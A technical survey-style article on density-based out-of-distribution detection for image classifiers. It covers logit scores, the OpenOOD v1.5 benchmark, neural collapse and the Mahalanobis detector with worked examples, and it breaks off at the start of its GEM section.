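# Feature-space density methods for out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

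## Background: features, logits and unfamiliar images

An image classifier assigns every picture to one class on a fixed list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of noticing when a picture shows nothing on that list. Feature-space density methods use numbers, called features, that a trained classifier already computes just before it scores the classes. They estimate how densely the training images fill different parts of the feature space, and they flag a new image that lands where training images are scarce. Most are post-hoc, meaning an engineer can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it.

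### From pixels to probabilities

CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives it as 3,072 numbers. Researchers often train ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on these photographs. All the network's layers except the last turn the 3,072 numbers into a vector z of K activations, called the penultimate features. Each activation roughly measures how strongly one learned visual pattern occurs in the picture. K is 512 in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 (Granz, Heurich and Landgraf, 2024, *WeiPer*).

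The last layer is linear. It holds a weight matrix W, with one row wᵢ for each of the C classes, and a vector b of C biases. From z it computes C class scores, the logits:

ℓ = Wz + b, which for a single class is ℓᵢ = wᵢ · z + bᵢ

The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the classifier answers with the class that has the largest:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

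For example, if three classes have logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

None of these outputs stands for "something else", so the model misclassifies every image of a new class, as Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) point out in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. The probabilities often don't spread out evenly enough to reveal that the image is unfamiliar, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each logit in the example gives −6, −9 and −10 but leaves the top probability at 0.936, although every class now has far weaker support. The length of z also matters. If the biases are zero, doubling z doubles the logits to 8, 2 and 0 and raises the top probability to 0.997. An image can therefore land well outside the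 region that the training images occupied and receive a more confident label than any of them. Standard training does nothing to prevent this, because the cross-entropy loss rewards a high probability for the correct class of each training image and does not cover the rest of the space.

Other unfamiliar images get a confident label simply because they look like a training class. ImageNet-1k, the standard large collection with 1,000 classes, contains the Monarch butterfly but not the Viceroy, which closely resembles it. Galil and colleagues examined 525 ImageNet classifiers, and each labelled more than half of the Viceroy pictures as Monarchs. If the two butterflies have nearly the same features, a better method of analysing those features will not help much.

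An image is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same classes and the same source as the training images. Other images are out-of-distribution (OOD), and in the usual benchmarks they show something that belongs to none of the training classes. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) distinguishes near-OOD images, which resemble the training classes in meaning or appearance, from far-OOD images, which plainly do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of a bottle is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD.

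### Scores, thresholds and two measures of error

A detector gives each image a single score, which is higher for images that look more in-distribution. It accepts the image if the score is at least a threshold λ and flags it otherwise. Developers can set λ using only ID images, for example so that 95% of them pass. This is convenient because nobody knows in advance what the OOD images will be.

The two most common measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. It doesn't require a threshold, and random guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when the threshold λ is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. The made-up scores below, sorted from high to low, are enough to compute both by hand.

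| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Ten ID | 96, 91, 87, 82, 79, 74, 68, 61, 53, 39 |
| Ten OOD | 84, 71, 61, 50, 46, 41, 32, 27, 19, 8 |

The AUROC is the percentage of pairs of one ID and one OOD score in which the ID score is higher. A tie counts as half a pair, as in *In or Out?* (2023) by Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Mueller and Matthias Hein. Three ID scores exceed the OOD score of 84, and six exceed 71. Seven exceed 61 and one equals it, which makes 7.5. Nine exceed each of 50, 46 and 41, and all ten exceed each of the last four OOD scores. The sum is 3 + 6 + 7.5 + 27 + 40 = 83.5 out of 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 83.5%.

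FPR95 requires accepting at least 95% of ID images, so with only ten, the threshold has to drop to the lowest ID score, 39, to accept them all. Six OOD scores are at or above 39, which makes the FPR95 60%. If the lowest ID score were 52 instead, the FPR95 would halve to 30%, but the AUROC would rise by only three points, to 86.5%. FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical ID images, so the ranking of two detectors can depend on which measure a paper uses.

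The meaning of "false positive" in FPR95 also depends on whether ID or OOD images are the positives. *OpenOOD* (2022), the report on the first version of a shared benchmark, took ID as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the report on its successor, treats OOD as positive. Read literally, its FPR95 is the share of ID images that a detector flags as OOD when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example that would be 70%, since catching the OOD image at 84 means flagging seven ID images. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that cite one another but use opposite conventions without comment. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

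### Two logit scores and the ideal rule

The simplest detectors use the logits and nothing else. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in 2017, and it remains the standard baseline:

MSP = maxᵢ exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020. The score, given below, is the negative of the energy, so high values indicate in-distribution images.

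energy score = log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The energy score reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy score of 4.07, and logits of −6, −9 and −10 give −5.93, although the MSP is 0.936 for both. As Granz and colleagues note, OOD images often produce lower logits, which is why both baselines work at all.

Neither score estimates density, which is probability per unit of volume and is higher where training data are more concentrated. If the density p(z) of ID features were available, a detector could accept an image when p(z) ≥ λ and flag it otherwise. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, call this the ideal classifier for the task and compare other scores with it. Their example has one feature, z, and two equally common classes that follow Gaussians (bell curves) of variance 1, centred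 at 2 and −2. A linear layer with logits 2z − 2 and −2z − 2 then gives exactly the right class probabilities, and calculating the scores for this example shows how far they diverge.

| z | Density p(z) | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (between the classes) | 0.054 | 0.50 | −1.31 |
| 2 (centre of a class) | 0.200 | 0.9997 | 2.00 |
| 5 (beyond both classes) | 0.002 | >0.9999 | 8.00 |

Both logit scores are highest at z = 5, where training data are about 90 times scarcer than at the centre of the class. The energy score lacks the term −z²/2. Adding it gives −1.31, 0 and −4.5, which match the logarithm of the density up to a constant. But this term is the same for both classes, so softmax cancels it, and training a classifier does not push the network to represent it. I think this is the best theoretical reason to estimate density separately from the class probabilities.

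Ranking images by p(z) alone is ideal only if OOD features are spread evenly over the space, because the best possible test compares p(z) with the density of OOD features at the same point. The rule also assumes that the network maps unfamiliar images to sparse regions. If a Viceroy's features lie among those of Monarchs, p(z) is high and the detector accepts the image. Low density can also have causes other than a new class. For example, the features of a blurred photograph of a dog may lie away from those of sharp ones. When Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted and restyled images as ID, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors on ImageNet-1k fell by more than 10%.

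Estimating p(z) also requires enough training images for the number of feature dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class for a 512-dimensional feature space, which is workable. ImageNet-1k has roughly 1,200 per class, and the features of ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, have 2,048 dimensions. That is too few images to measure the spread of a single class in every direction, so any practical detector must assume something about the density's shape.

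### Why features and not pixels

Deep generative models of the late 2010s made it possible to estimate the density of the images themselves, without using the classifier, since several kinds of them assign a likelihood to any image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained such models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The house numbers received higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 test images, so a detector with a threshold on that likelihood would have ranked them as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images.

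Part of the explanation is geometric. A Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, is densest at its centre, where the log-density is about 1,536 higher than at a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near the centre, because there is so little volume there. Nearly all lie at a distance of about 55, the square root of 3,072. A smooth picture with little contrast is like a point near the centre, in that it has a high density but looks nothing like a typical sample. Nalisnick and colleagues traced their result to a similar cause. The pixel values of SVHN have roughly the same average as those of CIFAR-10 but vary less.

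Penultimate features are better suited to density estimation than pixels. They have fewer dimensions, and training has shaped them to separate the classes, so images of one class tend to cluster together and much of the pixel detail that dominates an image likelihood is lost. But the geometric difficulty remains at K = 512, and the features may also lose the detail that marks an image as unfamiliar. In practice, researchers have mostly used classifiers rather than generative models. Zhang and colleagues excluded generative methods from their benchmark because, they said, these had not scaled to ImageNet and were generally less competitive.

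### The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark

Before shared benchmarks, papers on OOD detection used their own test sets, so their results were rarely comparable. OpenOOD v1.5 standardizes the data, the splits and the trained models. Its main settings are listed below, where K is the number of penultimate features.

| ID set | Classes (C) | ID test images | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Standard models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
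| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9,000 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 (K = 512) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 9,000 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 (K = 512) |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 45,000 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-50 (K = 2,048), ViT-B/16 (K = 768) |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21k, the larger parent collection of ImageNet-1k. NINCO contains 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues picked by hand. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, here 16 by 16 pixels each. The benchmark also covers Swin-T, another transformer, and a 200-class subset of ImageNet for experiments that need less compute.

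Much of the protocol is designed to avoid overstating detectors' performance. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also left out two older OOD sets whose images contain artifacts that make detection trivial. One of these, a resized version of the scene collection LSUN, is among the six OOD sets in Morteza and Li's experiments, so figures from the two papers are not comparable. Earlier authors had often tuned their detectors' settings on the test images; OpenOOD v1.5 reserves separate validation images for tuning, and their OOD categories do not appear in the test. The CIFAR results are averages over three training runs, and the trained networks can be downloaded from OpenOOD so that new detectors can run on the same features as old ones.

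The near and far groups are defined differently for CIFAR and ImageNet-1k. Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets for CIFAR by content. They found that hard to do with 1,000 varied ImageNet classes, so they sorted those sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) repeats this point. A low near-OOD figure on ImageNet-1k is therefore partly a result of how the near group was defined.

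The current version of OpenOOD is still v1.5. Zhang and colleagues published the journal version in October 2024, and GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, a June 2026 copy of the project page, lists v1.5 as the latest release and says the developers hope to build v2.0. They have kept adding detectors in the meantime. *OpenHAIV* (2025) mentions an offshoot, OpenOOD-VLM, for models that combine images with text. New work still uses the original splits and networks. For example, *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (September 2026) uses the official ResNet-18 checkpoints for both CIFAR sets.

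The ImageNet-1k part has a recently discovered flaw. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined the 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes, and confirmed that 655 of them show something outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that the original annotators had labelled an electric ray. OpenOOD v1.5 takes its ID test images from this validation set, so about 1.3% of them are probably OOD, and detectors are penalised for correctly flagging them. The 655 images are also very hard to detect when used as an OOD test set, and every combination of classifier and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried had an FPR95 of at least 51%.

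## Class clusters in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers

Density in feature space is a useful signal only if the features of training images cluster in some regions and leave others nearly empty. In small classifiers, they do this in a very regular pattern. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) first described this pattern, which they called neural collapse, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, and continued training long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. In this late phase, the features of each class shrank towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly.

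Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks in total, trying 25 learning rates for each pairing of network and dataset (10 for ImageNet) and keeping the one with the lowest test error. They trained each network for 350 epochs, or passes through the training set (300 for ImageNet), and measured the features of the training images at intervals during training.

### The four properties

Let μᵢ be the mean feature vector of the training images of class i, μ the mean over all classes, and mᵢ = μᵢ − μ the centred class mean. M is the matrix with columns mᵢ. S_within is the covariance of features around their own class mean, and S_between is the covariance of the class means around μ. The arrows below show what happens as training continues.

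| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| NC1, variability collapse | S_within → 0 |
| NC2, evenly spread means | ‖mᵢ‖ − ‖mⱼ‖ → 0, and cos(mᵢ, mⱼ) → −1/(C − 1) for i ≠ j |
| NC3, self-duality | Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0 |
| NC4, nearest class mean | argmaxᵢ (wᵢ · z + bᵢ) → argminᵢ ‖z − μᵢ‖ |

Under NC1, all training images of a class end up with the same features. Under NC2, the centred class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them. Under NC3, each row wᵢ of the final layer points in the same direction as the mean of its class. Under NC4, the classifier picks the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

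NC4 follows from the other properties in a few steps. The squared distance from a feature vector to a class mean is

‖z − μᵢ‖² = ‖z − μ‖² − 2mᵢ · (z − μ) + ‖mᵢ‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and under NC2 so is the last. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest mᵢ · (z − μ). If wᵢ is proportional to mᵢ and the biases match, the class with the nearest mean also has the largest logit. Papyan and colleagues proved the stronger result that, if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, NC3 and NC4 hold for the linear layer that minimises squared error. They proved the same for the linear layer with the widest margin between classes, which cross-entropy training approaches when the features are fixed and a linear layer can separate the classes.

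The term ‖z − μ‖² cancels in the comparison between classes, as −z²/2 did in the earlier one-feature example, but a detector that measures distances to the class means keeps it.

### The simplex arrangement

Mathematicians call the arrangement in NC2 a simplex equiangular tight frame. With two classes, the centred means point in opposite directions. With three they form the corners of an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. The cosine comes from the centring. If the classes are equally large, the centred means add up to zero, so with a common length R and a common angle θ,

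0 = ‖m₁ + … + m_C‖² = CR² + C(C − 1)R² cos θ

and therefore cos θ = −1/(C − 1). No set of C vectors of equal length can have wider angles between all its pairs, because the squared length of their sum would be negative.

| Training set | C | Cosine | Angle | Distance between two class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° | 1.49R |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −0.0101 | 90.6° | 1.42R |
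| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | −0.0010 | 90.1° | 1.41R |

Going from 10 classes to 1,000 reduces the distance between class means by only about 5%, provided the feature space has enough dimensions. The simplex needs C − 1 of them. (Papyan and colleagues' formal definition requires at least C dimensions, but their proofs use only C − 1, just as a triangle fits in a plane.) ResNet-18 has 512 features, far more than the 9 that CIFAR-10 requires or the 99 for CIFAR-100. ResNet-50 has 2,048, which is enough for the 999 that ImageNet-1k requires, but ViT-B/16 has only 768.

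*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) partly attributes the weaker contrast between ID and OOD images in transformers to this shortage. But the shortage alone may not matter much. The root-mean-square cosine between 1,000 vectors in 768 dimensions can be as low as 0.017, which corresponds to angles about one degree from a right angle. ViT-B/16 can't form an exact simplex, but its 768 dimensions allow a nearly even spread. If its clusters are poor, there is probably another reason as well.

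### How far standard networks collapse

Researchers usually track NC1 with the ratio

trace(S_within S_between⁺)/C

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that also works when the class means don't span the whole space. If the means are evenly spread, this ratio is close to the within-class variance divided by R², counting only the directions that the class means span. A value of 0.01 then means that a typical training image lies about a tenth of R from its class mean. At a value of 1, the typical distance is as large as R itself, and neighbouring clusters overlap unless there are many dimensions to keep them apart.

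By this measure, collapse depends strongly on the difficulty of the task. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that Papyan and colleagues measured a ratio of around 10⁻⁴ on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet. The clusters are therefore about 1% of R wide on MNIST and wider than R on ImageNet. Papyan and colleagues used only 600 ImageNet images per class, roughly half of the full set, which made the dataset easier to memorise. The 2026 paper's own ImageNet experiments also show incomplete collapse.

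Longer training doesn't reliably close the gap. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, two image sets for studying misleading correlations. The NC1 ratio did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Developers also have little reason to train for that long on ImageNet. In the original experiments, the ImageNet ResNet's test accuracy fell from 65.4% to 64.5% between zero training error and the last epoch, and the DenseNet's fell from 65.0% to 62.4%, although the VGG's improved. The optimizer also affects the outcome, according to *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026).

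The difference between convolutional networks and pretrained transformers is especially large. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, trained VGG-13 networks from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class version of CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet. They measured NC3 as the squared distance between the normalised matrices Wᵀ and M, which is 0 if the two are proportional and 2 if they are unrelated. The averages for each training set ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. These distances correspond to cosines between the two matrices above 0.93 for VGG-13 and below 0.58 for the transformers.

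A shortage of feature dimensions can't explain this result on CIFAR-10, where nine are enough. The transformer design doesn't rule out collapse either. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that when a small vision transformer was trained from scratch on MNIST, its NC1 ratio levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021, so a typical image was 13 to 15% of R from its class mean. The ratio took more than 400 epochs to fall below 0.05, even though MNIST is a very easy task. Pretraining seems a more likely cause of the weak collapse in the fine-tuned models, since their features keep structure from an earlier task unrelated to the new classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier favour this explanation but call their account of the mechanism exploratory.

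These measurements all concern training images, and the features of test images may not cluster as tightly. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports this mismatch for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the same pairing that OpenOOD uses. The paper also describes settings in which stronger collapse on the training set accompanied worse test performance. A density fitted to training features describes tighter clusters than new ID images form, so many ordinary test images will look somewhat unusual. Developers should therefore choose the threshold λ on ID images that the network did not train on.

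A low NC1 ratio can also miss a good deal of structure within a class. The pseudoinverse ignores every direction in which the class means don't differ, which for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is 503 of the 512 dimensions. Features could vary widely in those directions without changing the ratio. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports experiments on fully connected networks with six hidden layers. The NC1 ratio at the last hidden layer fell by two to three orders of magnitude, while a topological measure of within-class variability rose from between 0.01 and 0.11 to between 0.26 and 0.72. On three of the four image sets, the rank correlation between the two measures was about −0.9. These networks were simpler than a ResNet and trained with a squared-error loss, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that a cluster can become small compared with the distances between classes and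 still have a complicated shape.

### Which directions separate ID from OOD

If the classes organise the feature space, the directions that separate them may also reveal unfamiliar images. Granz and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most and orders them by variance. They computed the components from the training features and projected three groups of images onto the first 20: the training images, the CIFAR-10 test images, and CIFAR-100 images as OOD data.

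The densities along each of the first ten components have sharp spikes, which Granz and colleagues think are probably the class clusters, and the ID and OOD curves differ clearly. Along the next ten, the densities look roughly Gaussian and the ID and OOD curves are much more alike. The change after about ten components fits the simplex, in which ten class means span nine dimensions.

This was a visual inspection of one training set and one OOD set, but a numerical test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. One of the paper's detectors compares the density of the features with the density of their projections onto directions close to the rows of W. When Granz and colleagues replaced those directions with random ones, the detector's near-OOD AUROC fell from 90.5% to 69.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 70.7% on CIFAR-100.

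Pretrained transformers can behave differently. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, studied many ImageNet backbones and recomputed FPR95 using only some of the directions in feature space. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k achieved its best FPR95 mainly from the directions with the least variance. Similarly, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the leading detectors for their fine-tuned transformers included scores based on the part of a feature vector that the main components fail to reproduce, for near, intermediate and far OOD images.

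The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Granz and colleagues ranked directions by the variance of all training features, which is large wherever the class means are far apart. The standard Mahalanobis distance instead measures distance in units of the spread within classes. A direction in which the classes are far apart but each class is narrow therefore has high overall variance and low within-class variance. Such a direction is excellent for detection, because even a small displacement from the class mean is unusual. This can't account for all of the transformer results, because the scores that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found to work well deliberately discard the main components. It is reasonable to look for OOD images along the directions that separate the classes in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, but a detector that ignores the other directions in a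 pretrained transformer risks losing much of the signal.

### Where OOD features lie

Granz and colleagues also plotted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images by two of the logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier, zooming in on the cluster of one class. Most of the OOD images lie near the origin, where both logits are small. Some form a cone that extends from there into the class cluster.

The simplex gives a plausible explanation. In a fully collapsed network, all logits are equal exactly when z − μ is at right angles to every centred mean, so an image with such features resembles no class more than another. If an OOD image shares visual patterns with class i, its features would shift from there towards μᵢ, and they would shift further the more patterns it shares.

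| Position of z | Distance to μᵢ | Distance to each of the other nine means |
|---|---|---|
| At the overall mean μ | 1.00R | 1.00R |
| Halfway from μ to μᵢ | 0.50R | 1.17R |
| At the class mean μᵢ | 0 | 1.49R |

Real features match this picture fairly well. Kim and Yoon took ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, rescaled the features to equal length, and sorted the Mahalanobis distances from each image to all the class means. For ID images, the smallest distance was far below the rest, which were all similarly large. OOD images were comparatively far from every mean, and their smallest distance stood out much less. This pattern held on average for all six OOD sets used with each dataset, including the four far-OOD sets, so it is better supported than the cone, which was seen only in a single plot of near-OOD data.

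Neither finding limits how far an OOD image's feature vector can be from the training data in the directions that the logits ignore. If K is larger than C, two images can have identical logits but very different feature vectors, one of which may be far from all training data. This is another reason to estimate density from the features as well as the logits.

### What clusters offer a density estimate

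Clusters make estimating the density much easier because they suggest a shape for it, high around C centres and lower with distance from them. An image whose features lie between the centres is then suspicious even if the classifier labels it confidently. The assumed shape is harder to justify when clusters widen or merge, which tends to happen as the number of classes grows.

Some evidence suggests that tighter clusters help in practice. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite work by Harun and colleagues, who controlled the degree of collapse during training and reported that stronger collapse improved OOD detection but made the features less useful for new kinds of data. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's own experiments, the ranking of 22 detectors correlated with eight measures of collapse, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.70. They then trained a model on VGG-13 networks to recommend detectors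 from those eight measures alone. On ResNet-18 networks, its shortlists came much closer to the best available detector than any fixed choice did, cutting the average shortfall by 55 to 80%. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists of the same size did about equally well. Collapse therefore helps predict which detectors suit small convolutional networks, but there is little sign so far that the relationship extends further.

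Janiak and colleagues found that Mahalanobis detectors can also work with looser clusters if the features vary in many directions locally, because OOD images then have more ways to deviate. If the clusters collapsed completely, S_within would be zero and the training features would consist of only C points. We couldn't use them to estimate a density's shape, or how far from its class mean an ordinary new image may fall.

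The main limitation is that collapse describes only ID features, since the training loss doesn't constrain any others. A network could collapse perfectly on its training set and still map every unfamiliar image to one of the C class means, and a density detector would then accept them all. Even the theory behind Kim and Yoon's detector requires separate conditions for OOD images. It assumes that the distance from each ID image to its class mean is less than half the distance between two class means. With ten classes, that allows a cluster radius of up to 0.75R. An OOD image halfway between μ and μᵢ is only 0.50R from μᵢ, so it would fall inside a cluster whose radius was close to that limit.

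Tighter clusters would exclude this image, but not a Viceroy whose features match those of Monarchs. Stronger collapse could even make such matches more common, because in removing differences between images of the same class, the network may learn to ignore the marks that distinguish Viceroys from Monarchs.

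## One Gaussian per class: the Mahalanobis detector

When each class forms a cluster, the simplest model of the density is a Gaussian centred on each class mean. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced a detector based on this model, which is still a standard baseline. The Gaussians share one covariance matrix, so the model gives the clusters different centres but the same size and shape. An image's score depends on the distance from its features to the nearest class mean, in units of the shared spread.

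### Computing the score

Fitting the detector takes one pass through the labelled training images.

1. Average the features of each class i to obtain its mean μᵢ.
2. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix S from all the differences. This tied covariance is the matrix S_within from the discussion of neural collapse.
3. For a new image with features z, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean, Dᵢ(z) = (z − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μᵢ).
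4. Take the negative of the smallest distance as the score, M(z) = −minᵢ Dᵢ(z).

Suppose a classifier has only two features and two equally common classes, with means (4, 0) and (−4, 0). Within each class the first feature has variance 1, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated, so S = diag(1, 0.25). The points (6, 0) and (4, 2) are both 2 units from the mean (4, 0), but their squared Mahalanobis distances differ by a factor of four:

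(6, 0): 2²/1 = 4

(4, 2): 2²/0.25 = 16

The class varies less in the second feature, so the same displacement is more unusual there. About 13.5% of samples from this Gaussian have a squared distance above 4, and only 0.03% have one above 16.

Real feature spaces have hundreds of directions, and Dᵢ adds up the contributions of all of them. If S is invertible, the average squared distance from the training images to their own class means is exactly K, which is 512 for a ResNet-18. If the features are also Gaussian, the squared distances have a standard deviation of √(2K) = 32. An OOD image stands out clearly only if its squared distance is well over 32 above the average.

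Sharing the covariance is partly a practical necessity. ImageNet-1k has fewer images per class than a ResNet-50 has features, so a covariance matrix estimated from a single class cannot be inverted, as *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) also points out. Pooling the classes gives over a million images for estimating one matrix. On CIFAR-10 a separate matrix for each class is possible, but sampling error would inflate the distances of new Gaussian samples by about 11%, compared with 1% for the shared matrix.

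Even the shared matrix can be singular, for example if one of the K activations is zero for every training image. The usual remedy, which *Igeood* (2022) describes, is to use the pseudoinverse, which gives zero weight to directions in which the training features never vary. Movement along these directions then has no effect on the score, although it would be strong evidence of an unfamiliar image.

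### Why Gaussian classes give a linear softmax classifier

Lee and colleagues chose this model because it leads to exactly the kind of classifier that a network already has in its last layer. Let πᵢ be the share of images that belong to class i. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class i given z is proportional to πᵢ exp(−½Dᵢ(z)). The logarithm of this expression expands to

log πᵢ − ½Dᵢ(z) = −½zᵀS⁻¹z + μᵢᵀS⁻¹z − ½μᵢᵀS⁻¹μᵢ + log πᵢ

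The first term on the right is the same for every class because they all share S, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The rest is linear in z and has the form of a logit, wᵢ · z + bᵢ, with

wᵢ = S⁻¹μᵢ and bᵢ = −½μᵢᵀS⁻¹μᵢ + log πᵢ

In the two-class example, the logits are 4z₁ − 8 and −4z₁ − 8 if we omit the log πᵢ terms, which are equal. Neither logit depends on the second feature, so softmax gives the point (4, 2) the same probabilities as the class mean (4, 0). The squared distance of 16 between the two points comes entirely from the term that cancelled.

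The converse does not hold. Gaussian classes with a tied covariance imply a linear softmax classifier, but so do any class densities of the form h(z) exp(wᵢ · z + cᵢ), where h is any positive function, because h cancels in the same way. A softmax layer that classifies well is therefore no evidence about h, which largely determines how quickly the density falls with distance from the training data.

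Lee and colleagues tested the model by assigning CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN test images to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, and got about the same accuracy as with softmax. But h cancels from this comparison too, so the test supports the boundaries between classes and not the densities. Two later papers also give reasons to doubt the tied covariance. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) calls it implausible because softmax training tends to stretch classes outwards in different directions. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) reports larger differences between the ImageNet class covariances of a ViT-B/16 than sampling error would produce. The case for the detector therefore rests mostly on its performance in practice.

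### Input perturbation and the layer ensemble

The original detector has two additional parts. The first changes the image x slightly before scoring it. It calculates how the score depends on each pixel and moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓM)

This helps if the change improves the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. The second part averages each feature map to a single number at several depths of the network, computes a Mahalanobis score at each depth, and adds up the scores with weights from a logistic regression.

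Lee and colleagues measured the effect of both parts on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set. ODIN, in the last row, is an older detector that perturbs the image in a similar way but uses softmax probabilities.

| Detector | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.88 | 67.53 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate features only | 93.92 | 45.49 |
| Mahalanobis with perturbation | 98.30 | 7.74 |
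| Mahalanobis with layer ensemble | 98.37 | 8.55 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 99.14 | 3.58 |
| ODIN | 96.65 | 13.45 |

Without the additions, the Mahalanobis detector performs better than MSP but worse than ODIN. The weakness of the additions is that ε and the layer weights have to be tuned. Lee and colleagues tuned them using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD set used for testing. When they used adversarial images instead of the OOD images, the AUROC of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 fell from 98.4% to 84.4% on SVHN and from 98.2% to 82.3% on LSUN. Kamoi and Kobayashi found a similar drop for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 97.4% with settings tuned for that set, but 71.9% when the tuning didn't use Tiny ImageNet.

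Image artifacts may also have made the ensemble look better than it is. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often separated Tiny ImageNet and LSUN from CIFAR-10 better than the final features did. They used versions of both sets shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and the OpenOOD developers later rejected resized LSUN because of artifacts. Early layers respond to fine pixel patterns, so they would pick up such artifacts easily.

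Most later users have dropped both additions. Kim and Yoon define the Mahalanobis detector on the penultimate features alone, as do Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, and Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues in *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (2024). In this form, the detector has no settings to tune and needs no OOD images.

### GEM: from the smallest distance to the mixture density

The smallest distance gives the log-density of the nearest Gaussian, up to a constant, but the model's density at z is an average over all C Gaussians. If the classes are equally common, it is

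p(z) = (1/(Cβ)) Σⱼ exp(−½Dⱼ(z)), where β = √((2π)ᴷ|S|)

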